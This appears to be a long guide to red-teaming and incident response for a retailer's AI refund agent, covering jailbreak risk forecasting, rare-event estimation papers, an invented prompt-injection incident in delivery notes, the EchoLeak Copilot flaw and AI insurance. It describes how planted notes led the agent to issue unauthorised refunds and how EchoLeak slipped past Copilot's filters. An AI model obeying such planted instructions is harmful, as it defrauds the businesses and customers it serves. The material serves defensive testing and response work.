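4. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. The points often lie close to a straight line.
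5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, then convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 lies has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of fooling the refund agent, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The tenfold increase in lies has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from six to three. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the most dangerous of 10,000 lies would have a 3% chance of success, and the most dangerous of 100,000 an 18% chance.

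Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict 90,000. The mean error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

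Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

The method has serious limits for a refund agent. It assumes that attackers' queries come from the same mix as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. It depends on only ten scores, so an unusual sample can tilt the line. Jones and colleagues gave no margins of error and never checked a forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the test.

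In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, predicting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Such a forecast goes badly wrong when a dangerous kind of input is common enough to turn up in use but too rare to turn up in the test. If the retailer's sample contains only typed lies, for example, a line drawn through their scores cannot predict what happens when a customer uploads a photograph with hidden instructions.

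They propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a simple maze with traps, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 60 and 14, and it also lowered the worst risks. But a retailer that rents its model usually cannot retrain it this way. The largest language model they trained also had only 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

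Other researchers have worked on measuring the tiny probabilities that such forecasts require. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing each harmful request once can miss most of those a model will sometimes comply with. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 replies to each.

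To avoid sampling 10,000 replies each time, the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled replies from it, and corrected for how much more likely it was than the original to produce each reply. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and each of those replies is 1,000 times more likely than in the original, the original's rate is 0.02%. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. It also showed that a result for one wording of a request may not hold for another. An innocent rephrasing of one request raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in eight million to 28%.

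Several 2026 papers try to measure still rarer events:

- Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted methods from statistical physics, which repeatedly make small changes to a reply and keep those that move towards the rare behaviour.
- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. Six steps with a one-in-ten chance each, for example, make a one-in-a-million event. It also proposes a way to score estimates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.
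- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often, then correct for the alteration as Angell and colleagues do. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one type of event rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

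Yang and colleagues worked with models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of samples. Even then, they had to allow for errors of more than a factor of ten for the rarest events on the smaller model. Their method and Angell's also need access to the model's weights, which the retailer doesn't have.

The retailer could still try the basic forecast by running 1,000 different lies 100 times each, dropping the hopeless ones early to save money. That might take tens of thousands of conversations and would produce a rough warning at best. For a rare but ruinous failure, such as the agent sending out the whole order database, restricting the agent's permissions so that this can't happen is more useful than estimating its probability.

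### When the attacks have changed too

In July, the testers used new attacks as well as old ones, so the overall rate cannot show by itself whether the agent changed. Suppose the results break down like this:

| Attacks | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression suite | 3 of 300 (1%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| New attacks and exploration | 21 of 900 (2.3%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Total | 24 of 1,200 (2%) | 48 of 1,200 (4%) |

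The agent resisted the old attacks as well as before. The entire increase came from attacks that the testers had not used in June, perhaps because the testers had become more skilled. A retailer that reported only the total would probably blame the agent, but it would miss the new danger if it reported only the results from the fixed suite.

When NIST evaluated an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. But the success rate rose dramatically when NIST's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for the upgraded model. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the result did not depend on tricks that worked only on the first set.

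To tell whether the attacks got better or the agent got worse, the retailer can run July's new attacks on June's version of the agent, if the provider still offers the same model. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 allow this kind of comparison. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the company's testers had switched to a new set of 1,130 attacks because Claude models were already close to the top score on the old benchmark. They ran the new set on both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the improvement from 5.5% to 2.0% is not due to the change of benchmark.

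The retailer should rerun all 900 attacks on both versions, not just the 45 that worked. Some of the 45 succeeded by luck and would fail on a second try against either version, so rerunning only those would make June's agent look safer than it was. An automated attacker also adapts its wording to the agent it is attacking, so attacks developed on July's agent may work less well on June's. The retailer can check for this by also running June's new attacks on July's agent.

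The fixed suite's attack success rate can rise even if the agent stays the same, because testers add each month's successful attacks to the suite. The retailer should therefore compare only the attacks that appeared in both months, one by one. If an attack worked in none of its five runs in June and all five in July, luck is an unlikely explanation. For an attack whose true success rate has not changed, the chance of that pattern is at most one in 1,024. If none of the 60 attacks' true success rates has changed, the chance that at least one would show the pattern is at most about 6%.

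## What to do when a test finds a vulnerability

Suppose the retailer lets its refund agent read the delivery notes that customers add to their orders, such as "leave it with the neighbour". In the August round, a tester writes in one of these notes that a manager has approved a full refund, then asks the agent only where the parcel is. The agent refunds $180. No real money is lost because the tester is using a test copy, but the live agent reads the same kind of notes and is still serving customers.

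### The procedure

The retailer could take these nine steps in order after finding a severe vulnerability. The deadlines are illustrative and run from the first successful attack unless the table gives another starting point.

| Step | Owner | Deadline | Evidence needed to close the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the failure | Lead tester | 2 hours | The full conversation, and how often the attack works when repeated |
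| 2. Rate its severity | Security manager | 2 hours | The rating and the reasons for it |
| 3. Contain it | Engineer on call | 4 hours | Copies of logs and settings from before the change, and proof that the attack no longer pays |
| 4. Search for earlier use | Fraud analyst | 24 hours | The search method, the period covered and every match |
| 5. Repair it | Engineering manager | 10 days | What changed and who approved it |
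| 6. Retest | A tester who did not work on the repair | Before release | Results for the original attack, reworded versions and honest requests |
| 7. Add it to the regression suite | Lead tester | Before the next round | The new tests and their rules for success |
| 8. Inform those affected | Legal and communications staff | 3 days, or sooner if a law or contract says so | Copies of the messages |
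| 9. Review the cause | Operations director | 2 weeks after the repair | A written cause, and further actions with owners and dates |

Confirming a vulnerability takes more work in an AI agent than in ordinary software because the same attack may succeed only some of the time. The tester should repeat the attack about 20 times from the same starting point. Even if every repeat fails, the true success rate could be as high as about 15% (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence), so the tester shouldn't dismiss the first success as a fluke.

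The severity rating depends on how much harm a successful attack does, who could attempt it, how often it works and whether anyone has already used it. A fraudster who opens 50 conversations a day would make about $3,500 a day from $200 refunds if the attack worked 35% of the time, and $200 a day if it worked 2% of the time. The retailer could reserve the "severe" rating for attacks that strangers can repeat for money or use to obtain personal data. It might allow 30 days to fix a vulnerability that takes inside knowledge to exploit, and a fix for rude replies could wait until the next planned release.

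If money is already leaving the live system, the retailer should contain the problem first and confirm the details afterwards.

### Choosing how to contain it

Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before it goes live. The plan should also name the person who can switch the agent off, so that staff don't have to search for a director after hours.

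| Choice | What it stops | Main drawback | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | All misuse of that tool | Staff have to issue every refund | The attack works often and nobody knows why |
| Lower a limit | Part of each theft | Attackers can repeat smaller thefts | Large refunds are rare among honest customers |
| Require approval | Thefts that a person can recognise | It takes staff time, and tired staff may approve everything | The risky cases are easy to pick out |
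| Revert to an earlier version | Faults that arrived with the latest change | Older weaknesses may return, and the provider may have retired the old model | The failures began just after an update |
| Stop the service | Every attack through the agent | Customers need another way to get help | The agent is leaking personal data and nothing narrower works |

Suppose the agent issues 20,000 refunds a month and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours a month. If only 5% of refunds involve an order with a delivery note, checking just those would take 50 hours, so requiring human approval for them is reasonable.

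Engineers could also add a filter that blocks the wording of the attack. This is quick, but a fraudster can rephrase the note, so the retailer should not rely on the filter alone.

Containment can destroy evidence. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends copying the evidence before containing the problem. The copies should include the agent's exact replies and the delivery notes, in case customers can edit the notes later.

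Brennen's list of topics for a response policy includes when to watch an attacker and when to intervene. Watching may reveal accomplices, but each further theft could cost the retailer up to $200. The retailer will usually do better to cut the attacker off, unless the police ask it to wait.

### Searching for earlier use

The fraud analyst now checks whether anyone has used the trick on the live agent. The analyst should search for the trick's result, a refund in a conversation where the customer never asked for one, because searching for the tester's exact words would miss other versions. The analyst can then read the notes on those orders.

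The search can go back only as far as the logs. If the retailer keeps conversations for 30 days and the agent has been reading notes for 90, the analyst cannot check the first 60 days this way. Payment records may go back further, but they won't show what the customer said.

If the analyst finds nothing, the case remains a vulnerability and the retailer continues with the repair. If the analyst finds only blocked attempts, the retailer has had a near miss and should raise the severity rating, because somebody outside the company already knows the trick. It should also check whether the safeguard would stop a more careful attacker. For example, the $200 cap would block a planted request for $900 but not one for $180.

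If money has been lost or personal data has leaked, the retailer treats the case as an incident, and one person takes charge of the whole response. Engineers repair the vulnerability while the fraud team freezes accounts and tries to recover money, and lawyers check the reporting deadlines. The retailer also notifies its insurer, since its policy may set a separate deadline for notice.

The analyst should not assume that every wrong refund was a theft. An honest customer might have written "refund me if this comes after Friday" in the note and received an early refund by accident. According to Brennen, 95% of 169 AI incidents in a 2021 analysis involved no attacker, although all happened before today's chatbots.

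### Repairing and retesting

A few passed retests are weak evidence that a repair to an AI agent worked, whereas a programmer who fixes ordinary software can often show that the same input will never cause the fault again. If an attack worked 5% of the time before the repair, there is a 60% chance that ten attempts would all fail even if the repair did nothing. Testers need 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. They also need to reword the attack, because an agent told to ignore "manager approvals" might still obey a note that mentions a court order.

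The model provider may be partly at fault. To check, Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the prompts on the underlying model without the software built around it. If the model alone also follows commands hidden in a document, the retailer should send the provider a full record. It should not wait for a new model, though, because the retailer itself decided to let text written by customers influence payments.

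Disputes over responsibility are common, and a May 2026 post by CoSAI says they start almost immediately. CoSAI's framework makes providers responsible for the model's basic robustness and standard safeguards. The companies that build and run applications are responsible for what they feed into the model, their own filters and detecting incidents. The retailer's contract should divide responsibility the same way, or at least name who responds when a problem is reported.

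A repair can also make the agent less useful. Suppose customers make 20,000 valid claims a month and the repair cuts the share that the agent pays from 96% to 90%. The agent would wrongly refuse 1,200 more valid claims a month, which could easily cost the retailer more than the thefts. The 200 honest requests in a monthly round would probably be enough to detect a fall that large, but too few to detect a fall of two percentage points, which would still mean 400 more wrongful refusals a month.

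### A dated example

In this invented timeline, fraudsters find the weakness before the testers do.

| Date | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | An update lets the agent read delivery notes. | Product manager |
| 19 July | A customer plants a false approval in a note and receives the first unauthorised refund. | Nobody notices |
| 11 August, 10:00 | A tester makes the same trick work on the test copy. | Lead tester |
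| 11:30 | The attack has worked in 7 of 20 repeats. The retailer rates it severe. | Security manager |
| 12:15 | After copying the logs, notes and settings, the engineer makes every refund on an order with a note require approval. | Engineer on call |
| 17:00 | The analyst finds 41 thefts of $180 each, or $7,380 in total, and six larger attempts that the cap blocked. The case becomes an incident. | Fraud analyst |
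| 12 August | The retailer freezes the accounts and informs its insurer and the model provider. Lawyers find no leak of personal data. | Legal team |
| 13 August | Engineers tell the agent to ignore commands in notes. The original attack fails in all 60 attempts, but reworded versions succeed in 9 of 120. The tester rejects the repair. | Independent tester |
| 18 August | Engineers hide the notes from the agent. The payment tool now rejects any refund without a recorded return or a lost-parcel report. | Engineering manager |
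| 19 August | None of 300 attacks succeeds. The agent handles 191 of 200 honest requests correctly, compared with 192 before. | Independent tester |
| 20 August | The repair goes live, with staff approval kept for another week. | Engineering manager |
| 27 August | Managers review the cause and end the extra approvals. | Operations director |
| 10 September | The new regression tests pass in the September round, and the case closes. | Security manager |

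The analyst can check the search against the test results. If the fraudsters' notes worked about as often as the tester's, there should be roughly 76 failed attempts alongside the 41 successes. If the analyst found no failures in the logs, the search probably missed some conversations, or the fraudsters had a more reliable version of the trick.

The second repair works better because it doesn't depend on the agent recognising a suspicious note. But it doesn't stop a customer from falsely reporting a lost parcel.

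### Finding the cause

It would be easy to end the review with "the agent believed a false note", but that explanation would not prevent the next incident. Trout and colleagues recommend looking at three kinds of technical cause, and at the organisation's decisions as well. At the retailer, a review along those lines might find:

- **In the system,** the agent could issue a refund without a recorded claim.
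- **In the circumstances,** anyone who placed an order could write text that the agent would read.
- **In the agent's reasoning,** it treated a customer's note as a manager's instruction.
- **In the organisation,** somebody classed the July update as minor because it only let the agent read more data, so nobody tested for planted instructions.

To establish this, investigators need the same details about the live conversations as testers record for each attempt. Some evidence may be outside the retailer's control. Trout and colleagues give the example of an agent misled by a web page that has since changed or disappeared. They also discuss examining the model's internal activity, but researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are, and a provider may be reluctant to give investigators the necessary access. The logs should be enough for a loss of $7,380.

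### EchoLeak and later flaws in Copilot

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could steal a company's data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee never clicked on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past several defences:

1. The email contained hidden instructions that Microsoft's detector for such attacks did not catch.
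2. The attack used a form of link that Copilot's link filter missed.
3. It relied on images that load automatically, so the victim did not have to click.
4. It passed through a Microsoft Teams service that Copilot's security rules trusted.

The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw and reported it privately. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, gives most of the dates:

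- **January 2025:** Aim found the flaw and contacted Microsoft.
- **April:** Microsoft attempted a fix. On 9 April it also reserved the flaw's public identification number, CVE-2025-32711.
- **May:** Microsoft discovered further security problems around the flaw.
- **11 June:** With the repair complete, Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public.

Aim's co-founder considered five months very long for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of attack to them. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and the entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, records no known exploitation. Microsoft repaired its own service, so customers did not have to install anything. But the entry gives no version number that customers could have used to check whether they had the repaired system.

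The entry shows that experts can disagree about severity. On a scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, or critical, while it scored 7.5, or high, in the US government's vulnerability database. Both scores reflect an attack that needs no account and no help from the victim. Microsoft's score was higher because the company judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker might also alter some data.

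Similar flaws have appeared since. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, covers a flaw that the security company Varonis found and named SearchLeak. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), an attacker who got somebody to click a link could steal emails, security codes and files. Varonis called the flaw critical, but Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click. In August, Microsoft fixed another Copilot flaw that Varonis had found. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes it as another attack through a specially made link.

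These were different flaws, so their appearance doesn't mean the EchoLeak repair failed. But all three let attackers use planted instructions to extract data, which is a good reason to test for the whole type of attack after repairing one example. The retailer should also set its own severity scores instead of copying someone else's, because a flaw that needs one click may be medium for Microsoft's average customer but severe for a company whose staff routinely click on links from strangers.

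### Reports from outsiders

Aim could contact a security team at Microsoft, but a customer who finds a fault in the retailer's refund agent may have no way to report it except through the agent itself. The retailer should publish an address for security reports, say what people may test, and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. It should apply the same deadlines to these reports as to its own findings.

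Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a similar case to AI companies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for sending each report to every company the flaw might affect. The shared system would help if the order-note trick depends on a weakness in the bought-in model, because other retailers that use the model may have the same problem.

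Publishing the details too early could help fraudsters. Aim waited until Microsoft had finished its repair, and the retailer can ask its researchers to do the same. The request is more persuasive if it includes a repair date.

### Legal deadlines

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, like the Illinois audit law, apply to large developers of the most advanced models, not to most companies that only use AI. The retailer is more likely to have duties under data protection law.

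| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
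| The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that decide how and why to use personal data | Breaches of personal data, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| US state breach laws | Businesses that hold residents' data | Breaches of certain kinds of personal data | Varies by state |

The order-note thefts involve no leak, so none of these deadlines would apply. If the planted text had also revealed the addresses of customers in Portugal, the retailer would probably have had until 17:00 on 14 August, 72 hours after the analyst found the thefts, to tell the data protection authority. If the leak had put those customers at high risk, the retailer would also have had to tell them without undue delay.

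All 50 US states have breach notification laws, as CoSAI's framework notes, but many of these laws do not cover a leak of only names and addresses. A leak of card numbers would be more serious, and the retailer would also have to tell its bank. CoSAI says that health care, finance and critical infrastructure have their own rules, and advises getting legal help to work out which apply.

### Published response guides

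CoSAI's framework is the most useful of three well-known guides for an engineer who has to act. It recommends different containment for different designs, such as disabling an agent's tools or clearing a chatbot's memory. It also includes sample procedures that security software can run. For prompt injection, the response depends on where the planted text came from. If a user typed it, staff suspend the session and review it. If it came from a retrieved document, the situation closest to the delivery-note case, they filter the document or check it more strictly.

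OWASP, a non-profit known for its advice on software security, wrote the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for security staff who know little about AI. The guide helps them distinguish AI incidents from ordinary computer attacks and find the part of the system that failed. The retailer's security manager could use it for training before an incident.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA focuses on sharing information. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities through an encrypted web form. According to ExecutiveGov, the playbook's checklist covers what happened, how the company detected it, and which systems and users it affected. The checklist would help the retailer write a clear report but not choose a repair.

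*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes plans at NIST for further US guidance, with separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction. The retailer needs a procedure for both, because its agent could lose money to a planted note or invent a returns policy.

### Emergency help from an insurer

A company with cyber insurance can often call a hotline at any hour after a data breach. Trout and colleagues write that the insurer then usually brings in a lawyer from a pre-approved list, who coordinates technical investigators and public relations advisers at rates agreed in advance. A small retailer would struggle to find and hire these people during a crisis.

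Much of this help would also be useful in an AI incident. Lawyers can work out whom to notify after a leak, and communications advisers can help the retailer explain it without speculating about the cause. But neither can find out why an agent keeps issuing refunds or return it to a safe state. Trout and colleagues say that specialist AI incident response is still at an early stage, and they urge insurers to add firms that provide it to their approved lists.

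Some policies pay only for firms the insurer has approved. Before buying a policy, the retailer should ask which AI specialists are approved, how quickly they can start and whether it may use its own. The retailer still needs an engineer who can contain the problem, because an outside specialist may spend the first few hours learning how the agent works.

Legal help can also get in the way of learning from a vulnerability. Trout and colleagues warn that companies may suppress an investigator's findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, as some have done after cyberattacks. Even if lawyers restrict the rest of the report, the retailer should make sure its testers and engineers receive the technical cause. Otherwise the testers may not know what to add to the regression suite.

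## What insurers ask for before they offer cover

The retailer may already have insurance for some of its refund agent's mistakes without realising it. Suppose it bought its cyber policy before it had the agent, and the policy never mentions AI. If the agent reveals a customer's address, the insurer may have to pay, just as it might if an employee had emailed the address to the wrong person. Insurers call this silent cover, because the policy covers AI losses without mentioning them. Cover that names AI losses is called affirmative cover.

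Silent cover costs the retailer nothing extra, but the insurer can remove it by adding an exclusion at renewal. The retailer would then need affirmative cover, and the insurer offering it will want to know what the agent can do and how often it fails.

### Silent cover and AI exclusions

Trout and colleagues think most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from silent cover, mainly in cyber, professional liability and general liability policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article about AIUC's findings, puts the share at more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure. This can only be an estimate, because policies that don't mention AI don't record how much AI risk the insurer took on. Some people in the industry told the Financial Times that such warnings are overblown and help to sell new AI policies.

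Insurers are preparing to withdraw silent cover, meaning cover for AI losses under policies that don't mention AI. According to S&P Global, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims involving AI systems such as chatbots. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April 2026 report by the news site The Information that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies.

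The 80% figure counts requests, not policies that now exclude AI. An insurer with an approved exclusion may use it for some customers and not for others. A retailer with good evidence about its agent might persuade its insurer to leave out the exclusion or at least narrow it.

Standard wording makes exclusions easier to add. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts policy forms for the US industry. The law firm Fenwick reports that in January 2026 ISO introduced a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability policies. This exclusion would probably make little difference to the retailer with the refund agent, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries, damaged property and a few other harms such as defamation, and would hardly have covered stolen refunds anyway. A similar exclusion in the retailer's crime or cyber policy would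 matter more. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) quotes a broker who says that some standard policies now contain "absolute" exclusions, which deny cover for any AI-related mishap.

Affirmative cover exists, but few insurers sell it. CSIS reports that CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) describes an HSB policy that covers small and medium-sized companies against lawsuits over their use of AI. According to CSIS, such specialist products offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be ample for a retailer whose worst AI incident so far cost $7,380, but far too little for an AI company facing lawsuits worth billions.

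Some buyers discover the gap in cover only when they try to insure an AI system. Phil Dawson of Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, told Newsmax about a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee but had to buy a special policy.

### An application for the refund agent

Insurers have no common application form for AI agents. Trout and colleagues recommend that industry bodies draft one, and CSIS finds no equivalent of the questionnaires that became a standard security checklist in cyber insurance. The retailer's broker may therefore have to answer different questions for each insurer.

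Suppose the retailer applies in October, a month after closing the delivery-note case. A thorough application might look like this:

| Part of the application | What the retailer sends | What the underwriter can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| System description | The model's dated version, its provider, the agent's instructions and data sources, and its 200,000 conversations a month | Whether the tests covered this system, and how many other policyholders depend on the same model |
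| Autonomy | A list of decisions the agent makes alone and those that need a person | Where nobody checks a mistake before it takes effect |
| Permissions | Refunds of up to $200, at most 1,000 a day, and access only to the logged-in customer's orders | The largest possible loss in a day |
| Safeguards | The payment tool rejects any refund without a recorded return or a lost-parcel report | Which protections still work when somebody fools the model |
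| Test reports | The last three monthly rounds and the latest test by outsiders | How the agent fails, and how hard the testers tried |
| Open findings | Each unrepaired weakness, with its severity, owner and deadline | Whether the retailer repairs what it finds |
| Incident history | 41 thefts totalling $7,380 in July and August, and six larger attempts that the $200 cap blocked | How long the thefts lasted, and how the retailer noticed |
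| Responsible staff | Who can switch the agent off, who approves changes, and their deputies | Whether somebody can act at 3 a.m. on a Sunday |

Descriptions of AI products usually give too little attention to permissions. AIUC suggests measuring an agent's exposure by the value and speed of the payments it can make, the number and sensitivity of the records it can read, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. At the retailer, 1,000 refunds in a day at the $200 cap would cost $200,000. The July thefts went unnoticed for 23 days. If every refund over that length of time were fraudulent and at the cap, the loss would be $4.6 million.

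The actual thieves took less than 0.2% of the worst-case loss, so the worst case is a poor guide to the likely loss. It does help the underwriter judge how large a claim could become, and it helps the retailer find a cheap way to look like a better risk. An alarm that reliably stopped such thefts within two days would cut the worst case to $400,000 without any change to the model.

An underwriter should not automatically prefer an applicant with no reported incidents, because a company that keeps no logs and runs no tests will have few to report. The retailer's incident history may be embarrassing, but it shows that the retailer found the thefts itself, worked out how they happened and rejected a repair that did not work. This is evidence of how it would handle another theft. The retailer also has to report its incidents accurately, since a false answer can endanger a later claim.

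The retailer has little reason to delay its application until every open finding is closed. An underwriter can learn more from a known weakness with an owner, a deadline and a temporary safeguard than from an empty list, which could mean that the testers were not very good.

### What a test report adds to a questionnaire

A questionnaire records what the applicant believes or is willing to say. In early August, an insurer might have asked the retailer whether it protected its agent against prompt injection. If the retailer had a filter on customers' chat messages, it could have truthfully answered yes. Days later, a tester planted a delivery note that led the agent to issue an unauthorised refund in 7 of 20 repeats.

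CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what the customers use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist, so they struggle to tell careful applicants from careless ones.

Trout and colleagues cite two surveys to argue that underwriters are too trusting. Almost half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters surveyed thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in the other survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the surveys asked different groups different questions, and a company can manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature system for governing agents.

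A test report is harder to fake than a reassuring answer, but only if it contains enough detail. AIUC proposes that an assurance record should identify:

- the configuration that assessors examined and what the company allows it to do
- the version of the criteria they used
- the date and scope of the tests
- open findings and any conditions on using the system
- what the company must monitor, and which changes require a new assessment
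- the person accountable for the system
- its current status, such as approved, restricted or suspended

This works well as a cover sheet, but an underwriter also needs the methods, limitations and results, which AIUC puts in a longer package of evidence. The retailer could write that in September its testers held 1,200 hostile conversations with the version now in use, and 18 led to a harm on its list. In 15 of those, the agent promised a refund that the payment tool would have blocked, and in the other three it paid out a total of $410. Writing only that "the agent passed more than 1,000 security tests" would be nearly useless to the underwriter.

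The underwriter should check whether the system has materially changed since the date of the report. If the retailer switched to a new model on 1 October, its September results are for a system it no longer uses. Before signing, the insurer could ask the retailer to rerun the regression suite and test a sample of new attacks.

Underwriters can also ask for the records behind the results. AIUC advises against treating a model's written reasoning as proof of why it acted, because the reasoning may not reflect what the model did. It prefers records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and consequences. In a refund dispute, the payment log and the customer's message are better evidence than the agent's explanation.

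The retailer should not email the full report to ten insurers, because it contains working instructions for stealing refunds. It could send a summary and let an insurer that is serious about offering cover read the test conversations under a confidentiality agreement. AIUC's standard asks companies to store testing material securely and restrict access to it.

A questionnaire remains useful for facts that adversarial testing cannot reveal. Testers may discover that an agent pays refunds it is not allowed to pay, but they will not learn whether anyone who can switch it off is available.

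### What insurers say they require

Insurers' public statements about evidence are brief, and some of the best-known ones come through other people.

| Insurer | What it does or asks before offering cover | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Tests models for vulnerabilities, and checks whether the applicant's risk management follows international standards | Newsmax, which quotes an Armilla executive |
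| Beazley | Asks structured questions about AI governance | CSIS |
| Munich Re | Evaluated a mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures | CSIS |
| The unnamed insurers behind the ElevenLabs policy | Offer cover to companies that hold an AIUC-1 certificate | ElevenLabs and AIUC |

Armilla comes closest to requiring an adversarial test. Good results don't guarantee cover, because Armilla avoids some uses altogether, such as medical diagnosis and mental health. Beazley asks about governance, perhaps who approved the agent and who supervises it. An applicant could presumably answer well without ever having attacked its own system.

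Companies that sell tests or advice describe stricter requirements. In its announcement, ElevenLabs presented AIUC's test results as something insurers require before they can underwrite AI. EPC Group, a consultancy that offers companies an "evidence pack" for AI insurance, says the new affirmative insurers underwrite only on documented evidence of governance. It bases its list of requirements on meetings with six insurers. EPC Group says Beazley and QBE have begun to cap AI losses at around 10% of a policy's limit, which would leave $500,000 of AI cover in a $5 million policy.

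These sellers may well be right, since they talk to insurers more often than most of their customers do. But they profit when a company believes it needs more evidence, and a summary of a meeting can't replace the insurer's own form. The retailer should ask its broker for the actual questions before paying anyone to help answer them.

No insurer appears to have publicly made monthly adversarial testing a condition of cover. The most frequent testing tied to an AI policy is every three months, which AIUC-1 requires for its certificate. An insurer could still ask for monthly tests in a private quotation. Unless one does, the retailer should decide whether to test monthly based on the losses this might prevent.

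### Who wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*

Trout and colleagues make the fullest argument for including tests in underwriting. They want insurers to ask about safeguards, AI knowledge and governance, then run or require performance evaluations and red teaming, with chaos testing where it applies. They also want insurers to encourage or require regular tests during the policy period.

The paper appeared in July 2026. Its authors' affiliations matter because AIUC sells much of what the paper recommends. Lead author Cristian Trout works for AIUC, as do three of the other 36 authors, including co-founders Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani. Four authors work for the insurer QBE, one for the insurer Generali and three for the broker Aon. Others come from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI and Anthropic.

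According to a note in the paper, only Trout necessarily endorses all of its claims, and listing the other authors does not commit their employers. The presence of QBE authors therefore does not show that QBE requires its customers to do red teaming. The range of authors is still some evidence that people in insurance take the idea seriously, but many of the paper's recommendations are things insurers do not yet do.

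### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is AIUC's standard for AI agents. Its 15 July 2026 version has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Limebear writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article on ElevenLabs' website, that these break down into 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, depending on what the agent does.

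Several requirements fit the refund agent closely:

| Subject | What the standard's text calls for | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Adversarial tests at least quarterly, with an owner and a deadline for each repair | Jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in delivery notes |
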